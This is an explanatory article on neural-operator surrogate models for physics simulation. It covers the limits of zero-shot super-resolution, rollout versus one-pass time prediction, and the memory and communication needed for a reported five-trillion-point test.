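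Dependence on the grid can also break physical symmetries. For example, shifting the input along a ring should shift the output by the same amount. Bartolucci and colleagues trained four FNOs whose outputs differed between grids by about 10%, 20%, 43% and 99%. The models' errors after a shift were almost the same, at 11%, 21%, 46% and 104%.

### Experiments on finer grids

Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) make the most direct challenge to zero-shot super-resolution in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*. They tested FNOs on Burgers' equation, two-dimensional turbulent flow, and Darcy flow, in which a fluid seeps through a porous material. For Darcy flow, they trained models on four different grids and ran each model on all four. The table gives the mean squared errors in ten-thousandths, averaged over three training runs.

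| Training grid | Run on 16 × 16 | Run on 32 × 32 | Run on 64 × 64 | Run on 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 12 | 20 |
| 32 × 32 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| 64 × 64 | 14 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 128 × 128 | 18 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Every model performed best on the grid it was trained on. On the finest grid, the model trained at 16 × 16 had more than seven times the error of the model trained on that grid. Smaller increases in resolution sometimes raised the error much less. At 64 × 64, for example, the model trained at 32 × 32 had an error only about 40% higher than the model trained at 64 × 64. Moving to a coarser grid also reduced accuracy.

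A finer grid usually brings both more points and more detail, so the researchers tested the two separately. They first removed all waves with more than 8 cycles from the data and changed only the number of points. The predictions still contained short waves that appeared in neither the training data nor the test data. They then kept the grid at 128 × 128, trained a model on waves of up to 8 cycles and tested it on data with shorter waves. The errors again rose sharply among the short waves. In the turbulent flow, where the model uses each prediction as its next input, the false detail grew over time.

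These results seem to conflict with the steady FNO error in the Caltech and NVIDIA test. That error may have stayed steady partly because a single error score mostly reflects the largest waves. If most of a flow's energy is in broad swirls, a model can get the fine ones badly wrong and still score well. Sakarvadia and colleagues make this point about other models that appeared to do well on their turbulent-flow data. A 128 × 128 grid may also have been fine enough to capture nearly everything in the Caltech and NVIDIA flow, so that finer grids added little.

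### Why the training grid sets the limit

No training method can guarantee super-resolution for every problem. Subedi and Tewari (2026) prove this in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* by constructing an operator that computes one number from the input function and outputs it at every point, with a plus or minus sign that is fixed for each point but follows no pattern. A model can learn the signs at all the training points from a single example, but further examples on the same grid give it no information about the signs in between. In their test, an FNO trained on 128 points had a relative error of 0.7% on that grid, 96% on 256 points and 123% on 512.

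Temperature does not jump about like this, so the example is no reason to give up on super-resolution. It does show that super-resolution always depends on some assumption about what happens between the points. The natural one is smoothness. Suppose that neither the true solution nor the prediction changes by more than c per unit of length, and that the training grid has N evenly spaced points on a line of length 1. Then the mean squared errors satisfy

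error on the finer grid ≤ 2 × error on the training grid + 8c²/N²

Consider a metre-long rod whose temperature never changes by more than 10 degrees per metre, and a model trained on 100 points. The last term is 8 × 100/10,000, or 0.08. If the model is perfect at the training points, its root-mean-square error on any finer grid that includes them is therefore below 0.3 degrees. The bound is the same for a thousand points or a million, because only the spacing of the training points appears in it. (It assumes that the model has the input in full detail. If the input is also sampled, the resulting error comes on top.)

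*Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning* derives a similar limit in a different way. Its error bound is the sum of the errors from an imperfect network and imperfect training, the discretisation error on the new grid, and twice the discretisation error on the training grid. Using a finer grid after training reduces only the new grid's discretisation error.

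Solutions for heat flow and seepage are often smooth, but those with shock waves are not. Subedi and Tewari also trained an FNO on Burgers' equation without friction, in which smooth waves steepen into abrupt fronts. The relative error rose from 5.8% on the training grid of 128 points to 16% on 256 points and 20% on 512. The predictions were particularly poor near the fronts, which engineers often most need to locate.

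### Remedies

One remedy is to filter out waves that the grid cannot represent. As Gao and colleagues describe it, a CNO moves its values to a finer grid before applying the activation function, then removes the waves that are too short and moves the result back. In the squaring example, the CNO would calculate sin² 3x on 16 points, delete cos 6x and keep the average of ½, which avoids the false wave but also loses the real one. The next layer would then give 0.5 at x = 0, close to the correct 0.486.

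Sakarvadia and colleagues also saw this in practice. A CNO trained on a 16 × 16 grid matched the true solution for waves of up to 8 cycles and predicted almost nothing above that. They also gave an FNO the same kind of activation functions, but it still did poorly on grids it hadn't been trained on. They conclude that aliasing inside the network is only part of the problem, and that data at a new resolution are too different from the training data.

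A cruder form of filtering works with any existing network. The user resamples the input to the training grid, runs the network there and interpolates the output. The answers are consistent across grids, but resampling removes any input detail finer than the training grid.

Sakarvadia and colleagues recommend training on several resolutions at once, with many coarse examples and a few fine ones, which take more compute. Their models stayed accurate on all the grids in the mix. For Darcy flow, one such dataset took up 96% less memory than one with only the finest examples and cut training time by 86%. For turbulent flow, training time fell from 21.9 hours to 9.6. But training on only two resolutions did not consistently improve results at the other two, so the benefit does not reliably extend to grids outside the mix. The Caltech and NVIDIA team's U-Net similarly learned to handle three grids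 but still got worse on finer ones.

The two groups disagree about how much neural operators need this mixture. The Caltech and NVIDIA researchers say that neural operators are consistent across grids without it, though a few finer examples can reduce the remaining errors. They accept that some of the training data must be fine enough to show the relevant physics. On either view, training on both grids would suit an engineer who explores designs on a coarse grid and checks the best ones on a fine grid. It offers much less assurance for predictions on a grid finer than any in the training data.

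The governing equations are the other possible source of fine detail if the training data lacks it. Subedi and Tewari cite a 2024 paper, co-written by Anandkumar, in which FNOs failed to reproduce the short waves of a fluid flow when the training data lacked them. That paper proposed adding the equations to the training, but when Sakarvadia and colleagues tried this, their models became less accurate.

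Running a trained model at a finer resolution is like enlarging a vector drawing. A drawing of a leaf has clean edges at any magnification, but it has no veins unless the artist drew them. A weather model trained only on data with points 25 kilometres apart can produce a map with a value for every kilometre. If the model works well, that map will be smooth and will agree with the coarse one, but it can't show where individual clouds are.

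## Predicting a whole process in one pass instead of step by step

A grid samples time as well as space, and a surrogate model can cover time in two ways. In a rollout, the model predicts a short way ahead, uses that prediction as its next input, and repeats until it reaches the desired time. In one-pass prediction, the model takes the starting state and predicts the whole process, at every point and every moment, in a single run.

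Accelerated Understanding's model probably predicts a whole process in one pass. Summify's summary lists time as one of the model's four dimensions, and the hundreds of billions of values that Anandkumar mentioned to Latent Space make sense only if time is included. A fluid on a grid with 500 points per side has only 625 million values at any one moment. But neither source says that the model covers the full time span in one run. It might predict a long process in several blocks, each starting where the last one ended.

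### What goes in and what comes out

Suppose an engineer wants to see that fluid at 500 successive moments. A rollout model takes in 625 million values, returns 625 million for the next moment, and runs about 500 times. A one-pass model takes in the same starting state, plus anything that acts on the fluid later, such as a heater's schedule, and returns all 310 billion values at once.

An FNO can predict step by step, in a rollout, or in one pass. It applies Fourier transforms over space only for a rollout, and over both space and time for one-pass prediction. With the heated ring, a rollout model has to learn the factor by which each wave shrinks in one short step, exp(−νk²Δt), and applies it at every step. A one-pass model has to learn the whole curve exp(−νk²t) for each wave.

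The main drawback of one pass is how much memory it needs. With 32 channels per point and four bytes per number, the values inside one layer take 16 gigabytes for a single moment and 8 terabytes for all 500. A rollout program can save each state to disk and reuse the memory for the next one. A one-pass model needs all 8 terabytes at once, so developers have to spread the data over many processors. The amount of arithmetic differs much less. By the N log N rule, the Fourier transforms for one pass take about a third more operations than those for 500 separate steps.

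One pass can also be faster, because processors can work on all the moments in parallel. In timing tests in *Bridging Spectral Operator Learning and U-Net Hierarchies* (2026), rollout models had to run ten times in sequence to predict ten frames of a fluid flow, while one-pass models ran once. Mandl, Ricken and colleagues (2025) timed both designs on four equations in *Physics-Informed Time-Integrated DeepONet*. Their one-pass models were 3 to 50 times faster, though the networks also differed in size.

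### How errors grow in a rollout

Each step of a rollout starts from a slightly wrong state. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregression-Free Neural Operators for Time-Dependent PDEs*, derive how far the errors can build up. Let u be the true state and û the predicted one. In one time step the real process turns u into Φ(u), and the model turns û into F(û). The new error is

F(û) − Φ(u) = [F(û) − F(u)] + [F(u) − Φ(u)]

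The part F(û) − F(u) is the old error after the model has carried it forward. The part F(u) − Φ(u) is the fresh error that the model would make even from a perfect input. Suppose each step multiplies existing differences by at most L and adds a fresh error of at most ε. Starting from an exact state, the error after n steps is then at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

The table gives this limit for a fresh error of 0.001 per step.

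| Steps | Differences shrink 5% per step | Differences stay the same | Differences grow 5% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 2.6 |

If these errors are fractions of the true solution's size, 0.1 may be tolerable, but 2.6 makes the forecast useless. Most of the error in the last column builds up late in the run, because by then the early errors have had the most time to grow. Reducing the growth from 5% to 4% would help about as much as halving the new error added at each step.

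The formula gives a worst case, and in practice errors may partly cancel. But the new error at each step may also grow during the rollout. Duruisseaux and colleagues explain that developers usually train the model on true states, and its own predictions differ slightly from those. As the rollout drifts further, the inputs resemble the training data less.

A model's accuracy over a single step is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy over many. *Long-horizon prediction of three-dimensional wall-bounded turbulence with CTA-Swin-UNet and resolvent analysis* (2026) describes a network that had a lower single-step error than another but whose error grew much faster in the rollout. In some systems, errors stay small for longer. In *Fast Surrogate Modeling of Excitable and Oscillatory FitzHugh-Nagumo Dynamics* (2026), researchers used an FNO on equations that describe, among other things, how nerve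 cells fire. After 50 steps, the errors in the two predicted quantities were only about 0.5% and 0.7%, although the researchers warn that they could become serious over longer periods.

Developers can make rollouts more stable by adding noise to the training inputs, so the model learns to handle imperfect ones, or by training it on several consecutive steps. Training over many steps uses a lot of memory because the computer has to keep intermediate results from all of them, so developers usually limit how many of the steps they use to adjust the model. Zhang and colleagues instead compress the state into a smaller code, step that code forward, and convert it back into physical values. After 100 steps, their model's error was 50–85% lower than the best competing model's. Despite the paper's title, this method still predicts step by step.

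Taking longer steps is another option. In the last column of the table, ten short steps produce an error of about 0.013. A model that covers the same time in one long step will do better if its error is below 0.013, which is 13 times the error of one short step. *Long-time turbulence prediction at fine time steps using multi-stride neural operators* (2026) applies this idea to turbulent flow in a channel. A model taking short steps needed 3,999 of them to produce 4,000 snapshots. Another version jumped 32 snapshots at a time, making about 125 jumps, and filled the gaps with shorter steps. This made the rollouts more stable, though the flow's statistics still differed from the solver's.

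One-pass prediction covers the whole period in a single step. The model never uses its own output as input, so errors don't compound.

### What one pass gives up

A one-pass model has to learn a harder mapping than a rollout model. Most systems barely change over a short step, so a rollout model only has to learn a small correction to its input, while a one-pass model has to learn all the changes that accumulate over the period. It also gets fewer examples from the same data. A solver run with 101 snapshots gives a rollout model 100 pairs of "before" and "after" states, but a one-pass model only one example.

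The developer also has to choose the time span before training. *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* notes that a rollout can continue for as long as the user likes, while the one-pass version covers only a fixed interval. The one-pass model can give results at any moment within that interval. Li and colleagues trained one on 20 moments and ran it on 80, which has the same limits as any other prediction on a finer grid.

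A one-pass model cannot take in new measurements midway. If a sensor shows after ten minutes that a machine is hotter than predicted, the user of a rollout model can correct the state and continue, while the user of a one-pass model has to start a new run from the corrected state. The same problem arises if someone intervenes during the process, for instance by turning up a fan when a chip gets too hot. The one-pass model has to be given the fan's schedule in advance or learn the fan's control rule as part of the process.

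### Direct comparisons

The 2020 FNO paper compared the two designs on a two-dimensional fluid governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow. The models received the fluid's swirling motion up to time 10 and predicted it from then until a later time. FNO-2D, a rollout model, used the last ten states to predict the next one. FNO-3D predicted the whole period in one pass, with time as its third dimension. The table shows their average relative errors on a 64 × 64 grid.

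| Viscosity | Predicted up to time | Training examples | FNO-3D (one pass) | FNO-2D (rollout) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.0001 | 30 | 1,000 | 19.2% | 15.6% |
| 0.0001 | 30 | 10,000 | 8.2% | 8.3% |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 1,000 | 18.9% | 15.6% |

Predicting in one pass worked better for the calm, high-viscosity flow. For the turbulent, low-viscosity flows, the rollout worked better when the models had only 1,000 training examples, but the two were practically equal with ten times as many. This fits the idea that a one-pass model has more to learn and so needs more data. The one-pass model, FNO-3D, had about 16 times as many weights (6.6 million against 0.4 million), but each round of training took 39 seconds, compared with 128 for the rollout model.

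These networks are tiny by current standards, but more recent comparisons have no clear winner either. Mandl and colleagues trained DeepONets on times 0 to 0.5 and tested them well beyond that period. On Burgers' equation, the average error at time 1 was 13% for one-pass prediction and 94% for step-by-step prediction. On the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how the phases of a material separate, the errors were 20% and 110%. Both methods failed on the heat equation at time 5, with errors of 150% for one-pass prediction and 120% for step-by-step prediction, and on a chaotic equation at time 10, with errors of 111% and 120%.

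Time 5 was ten times the span the one-pass heat model had trained on. The model's error on validation data, which extended only to time 1, was about 0.7%. The test therefore mainly shows how badly a one-pass model can do outside its chosen interval. Mandl and colleagues were arguing for a different design, in which the network predicts only the rate of change and a conventional time-stepping method uses it to advance the solution. This design had lower errors on all four equations, at about 2% for Burgers' equation and 24% for heat. Stepping through time can therefore be at least as accurate as one pass if the model learns the steps well.

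The most lopsided result favours one pass. *FrFNO* (2026) studied an equation with memory, in which the next state depends on the system's entire past. Every model trained to predict a short period and run four times in a row had an error between 87% and 112%. Models that predicted the full period in one pass did much better in most cases, with a plain FNO's errors between 4% and 31%, depending on the grid. But a rollout that passes on only the latest state discards the history this equation requires, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary heat or fluid flow. In *Fourier Neural Operators for Rayleigh-Bénard Convection* (2026), which studied a fluid heated from below, rollouts added only slightly to the error.

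### Chaos and the limit of prediction

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Suppose they double every day, and a forecast is useful until its error reaches a certain limit. If the initial error is a thousandth of that limit, the forecast is useful for about ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately adds only about ten more days.

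This limit applies even to a perfect solver, because it comes from not knowing the starting state exactly. A rollout adds a new error at every step, and each one then doubles daily, just as a measurement error does. A one-pass model avoids that feedback but has to learn a mapping in which almost identical inputs lead to very different outputs. Duruisseaux and colleagues note that when one input has several valid outputs, a model tends to predict their average, which looks blurred. Something similar should happen when the outputs depend on differences too small for the input data to capture. Far enough ahead, a rollout may show realistic storms in the wrong places, while a one-pass forecast shows no distinct storms. Li and colleagues allowed for chaos in their 2020 comparison by using earlier end times for the more turbulent flows in the table.

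Beyond the predictability limit, a model can still predict statistics. No one can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next January, but the average January rainfall is fairly predictable. *Neural operator transformers capture bifurcating drift wave turbulence in fusion plasma simulations* (2026) treats point-by-point prediction over long periods as infeasible for turbulent plasma, so the researchers checked whether the model reproduced quantities such as the total energy. Rollouts have an advantage because they can continue indefinitely, and some weather models run for months of simulated time. A blurred one-pass prediction might give the right average but would understate the extremes.

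Heat flow in a chip is not chaotic, because temperature differences in solid material shrink over time, as the waves in the ring did. An error in the average temperature would persist in a closed ring, but a chip loses heat to its cooler, so that error fades too. Eventually the temperatures depend on the chip's power and cooling and hardly at all on its starting state. If the existing error shrinks by 5% per step and each step adds 0.001 of new error, the total never exceeds 0.02, however long the rollout.

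A trained network does not automatically have this stability. Mandl and colleagues' heat rollout, for example, had an error of 120%. In real chips, hot transistors leak more current, which produces more heat, but this feedback makes a chip overheat rather than behave chaotically. The air blown over a heat sink may be turbulent, but an engineer usually needs only its average effect to predict the temperature of the silicon. Both designs can therefore in principle predict a chip's temperature far ahead, and the choice between them depends mostly on speed, memory and whether the engineer knows the workload in advance.

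## What the five-trillion-point test involved

Press coverage of the test is brief. Dastin reported that it used five trillion pieces of data in a single prompt, and that the model can take in and produce so much information that "a lone computer might not handle it." Business Standard repeated the figure two months later but did not say what the data described.

Summify's machine-written summary of the founders' interview adds that a single sample was too large for one accelerator (a processor built for AI, usually a GPU) or even one node (a server holding several accelerators), so the company had to develop new infrastructure for sharding, which splits one input or model across many processors. The model works on raw data, whereas video models often average pixels or cut each frame into patches. According to the summary, the company reserves the full five trillion points for the most complex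 problems because smaller inputs are enough for exploring designs.

Processing five trillion points in a single prompt, so that distant points can influence each other, is harder than processing them in pieces. Any model can process five million separate inputs of a million points each, but then a hot spot in one piece has no effect on the piece next to it.

### How much data that is

A grid with 1,500 points on each of four axes, three for space and one for time, has 5.06 trillion points. If the company counted individual values instead of grid locations, the grid was coarser. A fluid has five values per location, so 1,000 points per axis would give five trillion values.

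It is also unclear how much of the total was input. If the model predicts a whole process in one pass, the user supplies only the first moment, which is 1,500³ (about 3.4 billion) points on the larger grid. The other 99.9% would be output. Language-model developers also count both input and output towards context length, so the company's figure is not unreasonable, but "prompt" would be an imprecise word for the whole total.

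A grid over the whole Earth with squares one kilometre wide and 100 levels of altitude would have about 51 billion locations. Five trillion numbers could record the temperature at each of them every 15 minutes for a day. On a chip one centimetre wide, 1,500 points across would be almost 7 micrometres apart, which is much too coarse to show individual transistors.

Each number takes four bytes in single precision, the usual format for such data. The next table shows how much memory the 1,500-point grid needs and how many accelerators it would take to hold it if each had 288 gigabytes, as Nvidia's B300 does.

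| What the accelerators store | Memory (terabytes) | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| One quantity, such as temperature | 20 | 71 |
| The five quantities of a fluid | 101 | 352 |
| The values entering one layer, with 32 channels | 648 | 2,250 |
| The values entering and leaving that layer | 1,296 | 4,500 |

A server with eight such accelerators has 2.3 terabytes of memory, so the temperature values alone would fill almost nine of them. A training sample with one trillion points would take four terabytes, which is consistent with the summary's remark about samples too large for a node.

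The figure of 4,500 accelerators is a rough guide. Half-precision numbers would halve it. Moving data in and out of slower storage could also reduce it, but the program would take longer to run. The figure would be higher if it included the working space that real programs need, or if the company's model has more than 32 channels, as it probably does.

Published work suggests that the true number could be much higher. In *Model-Parallel Fourier Neural Operators as Learned Surrogates for Large-Scale Parametric PDEs*, Grady, Khan and colleagues (2022) predicted solutions with 2.6 billion variables on up to 512 Nvidia A100 GPUs. That is about five million variables per GPU, compared with 1.1 billion points per accelerator in the estimate above. At that density, five trillion points would require about a million GPUs. An A100 has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, but this explains only a small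 part of the difference. Reaching five trillion points on a cluster of realistic size would require using far less memory per point, so the summary's emphasis on new infrastructure makes sense.

Memory may also explain why the model trained on smaller inputs than it handled in the test. When a model only makes a prediction, the computer can discard each layer's values once the next layer has used them. During training, it normally keeps the values from every layer because it needs them to calculate how to adjust the weights. For one trillion points, four layers and 32 channels, these values take up 512 terabytes, plus a similar amount for the adjustments and for intermediate steps. Training on one trillion points would therefore take roughly as much memory as predicting five trillion.

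### Attention and Fourier layers at this size

Standard attention would have to compare 2.5 × 10²⁵ pairs of points. With 32 channels, each pair takes about 128 arithmetic operations: 64 to calculate how relevant one point is to the other, and 64 to add its contribution to the average. One layer would therefore need about 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

At the speed reported in *ORBIT-2* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), one attention layer over five trillion points would take 56 years to compute. The paper's AI model, which adds fine detail to coarse climate maps, sustained 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on up to 32,768 GPUs.

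For a Fourier layer, N log N is about 2 × 10¹⁴. Transforming 32 channels and back takes roughly 7 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about 0.04 seconds at the same speed. In practice it would take longer, because fetching numbers from memory is slower than doing the arithmetic, but the gap between the two methods is still very large.

This doesn't rule out every kind of Transformer. In ORBIT-2, Wang and colleagues cut the data into tiles, so the work grows in proportion to the number of points instead of its square, and the model can process up to 4.2 billion tokens. If each point were compared only with the 10,000 points in its own tile, five trillion points would require 5 × 10¹⁶ comparisons, which a large cluster could easily manage. But attention within tiles doesn't connect distant points, so the model would need another way to connect them.

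### Splitting the input across processors

The two most common ways of spreading AI training over many GPUs do not help with an input this large. In data parallelism, every GPU has a copy of the whole model and works on different examples, so each example must fit on one GPU. In pipeline parallelism, different GPUs hold different layers, but all the data for one layer must still fit on one GPU. Grady and colleagues reported that a single GPU ran out of memory during training on three-dimensional problems with more than about 64 points per side.

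They turned to domain decomposition, which divides the physical region itself. Each accelerator stores one block of the data, along with that block's internal values and a share of the model's weights. The grid, with 1,500 points along each side, could be cut into 15 slices by length, 15 by width and 20 by height, giving 4,500 blocks. Each accelerator would hold 100 × 100 × 75 points in space at all 1,500 moments. With 32 channels, these would take up 144 gigabytes.

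After that, lifting, the local term W, the activation function and projection need almost no communication between accelerators, because they act on each point separately. Each accelerator receives a copy of the small weight matrices and applies them to its own block.

Operations that involve neighbouring points require a little communication between processors. The step-by-step rule for the rod uses the temperatures on either side of each point, so at the edge of a block the processor needs values from the next block. Each processor therefore sends its neighbours a copy of its outermost points. For each moment, a processor with a block of 100 × 100 × 75 points receives about 50,000 values from six neighbours, compared with 750,000 in the block itself. Conventional solvers work this way, which is one reason they run well on very large computers. Local kernels and graph layers with a small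 radius can use the same method.

A Fourier transform is harder to split up because every wave extends across the whole region. Fortunately, a transform in four dimensions is a series of one-dimensional transforms, first along one axis and then along the next. A processor can do these on its own if it has complete lines of data from one side of the grid to the other. The distributed Fourier layer introduced by Grady and colleagues therefore rearranges the data several times. On the example grid, it would work like this:

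1. The accelerators exchange data so that each has complete lines along the height and time axes, and transform those lines.
2. They exchange data again so that each has complete lines along the length and width axes, and transform those.
3. Each accelerator discards the high modes and multiplies the others by the learned weights. It stores only the weights for the modes it has.
4. Two more exchanges, with reverse transforms, return the data to the original blocks.

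These are all-to-all exchanges, since any accelerator may have to send data to any other. Each moves almost all the data an accelerator holds. Four exchanges of 144 gigabytes come to 576 gigabytes per layer, which would take about six seconds if every accelerator could send 100 gigabytes per second. The arithmetic would take about a quarter of a second at the per-GPU speed ORBIT-2 achieved.

Measurements on smaller problems show a similar imbalance. In *DRIFT*, Taghipour Anvari and Kaeli (2026) timed an existing distributed FNO with four layers on a grid of 128 × 128 × 64 points plus time, using 4 to 32 GPUs. Communication took up more than 97% of the running time, so faster processors would do little to speed up such a system.

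Most of this communication is wasted. Suppose the model keeps only waves of up to about eight cycles along each axis, or 16 coefficients per axis counting positive and negative frequencies. That makes 16⁴, or 65,536, coefficients per channel out of five trillion. The accelerators would send all the data across the network and then discard all but one coefficient in 77 million. *SciAI4Industry* (2022), which also covers distributed FNOs in three dimensions of space plus time, reduces the waste by truncating each group of axes separately. A processor can then discard unneeded coefficients along the axes it has already transformed before it sends the data on.

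Taghipour Anvari and Kaeli avoid rearranging the grid at all. A Fourier coefficient is a sum with one term for every grid point, so each GPU can add up the terms for its own block, and only for the modes the model keeps. The GPUs then add their partial sums together to get the complete coefficients, which are identical to those from the usual method. Each GPU multiplies its share of the coefficients by the weights, the GPUs exchange the results, and each one calculates the new values for its own block. In their tests, this made predictions 38 to 64 times faster and training 37 times faster, and communication fell to under 6% of prediction time.

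On the example grid, each accelerator would transfer about 50 megabytes per layer instead of 576 gigabytes, but this reduction depends on keeping few modes. Keeping ten times as many along each axis would make the set of coefficients 10,000 times larger, or 168 gigabytes. That is more than the accelerator's own block of data, so the method would be counterproductive.

Keeping few modes also loses detail. If the shortest wave is an eighth of the grid, or nearly 190 points long, the Fourier part of the layer blurs anything much narrower than a hundred points. Fine features still pass through the local term, but that term doesn't connect them to their neighbours. The model would accept five trillion points, but all its information about how they affect one another would pass through 65,536 numbers per channel. More modes, local kernels or a second set of layers could fix this, though each would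 place its own demands on memory and communication.

*Multi-Grid Tensorized Fourier Neural Operator for High-Resolution PDEs* (2023) instead splits the region into patches that the model processes in parallel. In a conventional solver, this requires only a thin margin of extra points around each patch, because little changes during one short time step. A model that jumps far ahead in one pass would need a margin so wide that splitting no longer saves anything. The method therefore gives the model full-resolution data for each patch, along with coarser views of the wider surroundings. For a patch of a heated block, for example, the model would receive the exact temperatures nearby but only rough ones at the far end.

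That is a reasonable approximation for heat, which loses detail as it spreads. It is riskier for sound or light, where a narrow pulse can cross the whole region intact. Accelerated Understanding says it uses neither compression nor the kind of patches found in video models, but it hasn't said whether its sharding keeps every long-distance connection at full resolution. A multi-grid design could arguably fit that description too, since it still uses all the original points.

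Moving data between storage and the processors also takes time. Kossaifi's slides list storage and input/output among the difficulties of scaling up neural operators. A fluid on the example grid would fill 101 terabytes, so a storage system that writes one terabyte per second would need 101 seconds to save it, compared with about 23 seconds for four layers of communication even with the wasteful method. An engineer who wants only the peak temperature would save time by having the accelerators find it before saving anything.

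### The comparison with language models

According to Dastin, five trillion pieces of data is about five million times what Anthropic's and Google's flagship models can typically take in. This implies a limit of about one million tokens for those models, which is realistic. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, released in 2026, also accepts up to a million, according to the newsletter issue *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*. Dastin compares the difference to reading *War and Peace* five million times in one sitting. In English, the novel is somewhat under a million tokens long.

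The comparison also holds for storage. *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier* (Lockwood, 2024) puts a typical token of English text at three to four bytes, about the same as a single-precision number. A million tokens therefore take up three to four megabytes, while five trillion single-precision grid values take up 20 terabytes.

But a grid value usually carries much less information than a word. If every second temperature along a rod is deleted, averaging the neighbours restores the missing values almost perfectly, whereas deleting every second word of a novel loses much of the story. The heated ring needed only two waves to describe it, whether the grid had 64 points or 1,024. The redundancy is far greater in four dimensions. If the shortest wave in a field is 30 grid points long, about 100 numbers per axis describe the field completely. That is 100 million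 numbers in all, or one for every 50,000 points on a grid with 1,500 points per axis. Text is redundant too, but ordinary compression software typically shrinks English only to about a third of its size.

Turbulent flows are less redundant because they have detail at many scales, but the equations still limit how much new information the grid contains. If a process is deterministic and nothing acts on it from outside, everything that happens later follows from its starting state, so the 3.4 billion points of the first moment determine the other 5.06 trillion. Calculating those later points may be very hard, but unlike the text of five million unrelated novels, they add no independent information.

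Computation also grows more slowly with input length in a neural operator than in standard attention. Making an input five million times longer multiplies the work of standard attention by 25 trillion, but the work of a Fourier layer by only about ten million. The extra computation lets attention pick out one sentence from a long document and use its exact wording, whereas a Fourier layer with few modes passes on only broad patterns. Because the two context lengths measure different abilities, their ratio is a poor guide to which system is more capable.

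### Comparison with large simulations

Conventional simulations are a better comparison because they do the same job, and some have used far larger grids. In *Simulating many-engine spacecraft* (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech, Nvidia, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and other organisations simulated rocket exhaust on more than 100 trillion grid points. Earlier simulations of interacting rocket plumes had covered at most seven engines, with about ten million points. The researchers write that their grid was 3.5 times larger than the one in the largest previous simulation of an incompressible fluid (one whose density stays constant), so that earlier grid had roughly 30 trillion points.

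A follow-up, *Shocks without shock capturing* (2026), describes a run much closer in size to the company's test. The run simulated 33 engines in an arrangement inspired by SpaceX's Super Heavy rocket, with exhaust leaving at ten times the speed of sound. The grid had 600 cells across each engine outlet and 3.3 trillion cells in total.

| Computation | Size | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
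| Distributed FNO by Grady and colleagues | 2.6 billion | Variables in a solution that changes over time |
| ORBIT-2 by Wang and colleagues | 4.2 billion | Tokens |
| 33 engines in *Shocks without shock capturing* | 3.3 trillion | Grid cells at one moment |
| Accelerated Understanding's test | 5 trillion | Data points, probably in space and time |
| Rocket exhaust in *Simulating many-engine spacecraft* | Over 100 trillion | Grid points at one moment |

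Accelerated Understanding's model is the largest of these AI models by a factor of more than a thousand. The count for ORBIT-2 may understate its size somewhat, because a token in an image Transformer often stands for a patch of several pixels.

The figures for the rocket simulations count only points in space, not moments in time. If the company's five trillion points include 1,500 moments, each moment has 3.4 billion points, about a thousandth of the grid for the 33 engines and less than a thirty-thousandth of the largest grid. A solver, like a rollout, needs only the current moment in memory. For a fluid on a grid with 1,500 points per side, the values at one moment take up 68 gigabytes, which fits on a single current accelerator. Even with several working copies, the whole problem would fit on one server.

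The test still has a point, because a solver might need tens of thousands of short steps, taken in order, to produce those 1,500 moments. If the model produced all of them in a minute, an engineer with a deadline might find it worthwhile to use thousands of accelerators. Comparing the two methods would require the running time and number of processors for each, and the company has published neither.

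### Accuracy at five trillion points

The test, as reported, is evidence that the company can coordinate many processors and run its model on an input far larger than any in published work on neural operators. That is a considerable engineering achievement, but it is not evidence that the model's answers were right.

Accuracy in training doesn't settle the matter either, because the test input was five times larger than the largest training input. If the extra points went into a finer grid over the same region and period, spread evenly across the four axes, the spacing would be only about 1.5 times finer. That might harm accuracy less than the doublings that Sakarvadia and colleagues tested, though their grids were much smaller.

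The extra points might instead have covered a larger region at the same spacing. A plain FNO assigns its weights by wave number, the number of cycles across the region, so in a larger region it would apply the same weights to longer waves. In the ring example, the wave with one cycle shrank to 0.905 of its height. On a ring twice as long, a one-cycle wave would be twice as long and should shrink only to 0.975, but the model would still multiply it by 0.905. A developer can correct for this by making the weights depend on physical wavelength. Whether Accelerated Understanding had to do so depends on which kind of enlargement it tested.

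ORBIT-2 is a useful precedent for how developers report such results. It reaches a resolution of 0.9 kilometres and 4.2 billion tokens, but the accuracy scores that Wang and colleagues highlight, between 0.98 and 0.99 where 1 is perfect, come from benchmarks at a coarser 7 kilometres. Accelerated Understanding's model has no published accuracy score at any size.

The company could compare the model's predictions with a conventional solver's without a record-breaking solver run. If the test covered 1,500 moments, a solver could calculate the same process on a modest cluster, saving each moment to disk for comparison. It would be even more informative to run the model again on the same problem with 750 points per axis, including time, or 316 billion points in total. If those predictions, interpolated to the finer grid, are just as close to the solver's, the other 4.7 trillion points made the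 computation 16 times larger without improving the prediction.

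## Training on simulations and on the equations themselves

The web has plenty of text for training language models but little physical data such as temperature fields, so developers of physics models generate most of their training examples with numerical solvers, the software they hope to replace. Accelerated Understanding does this too, according to Summify's machine-written summary of the founders' interview. The company also trains on the governing equations directly, by measuring how far the model's predictions violate them.

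### Where the examples come from

To make a training example, a developer chooses a starting state, runs a solver and saves the result. In *Learning Data-Efficient and Generalizable Neural Operators via Fundamental Physics Knowledge* (Ma, Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), each time step of a two-dimensional fluid simulation on a 256 × 256 grid took 2.8 seconds on one GPU. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps takes about 47 minutes, and a thousand such runs would take about 32 days.

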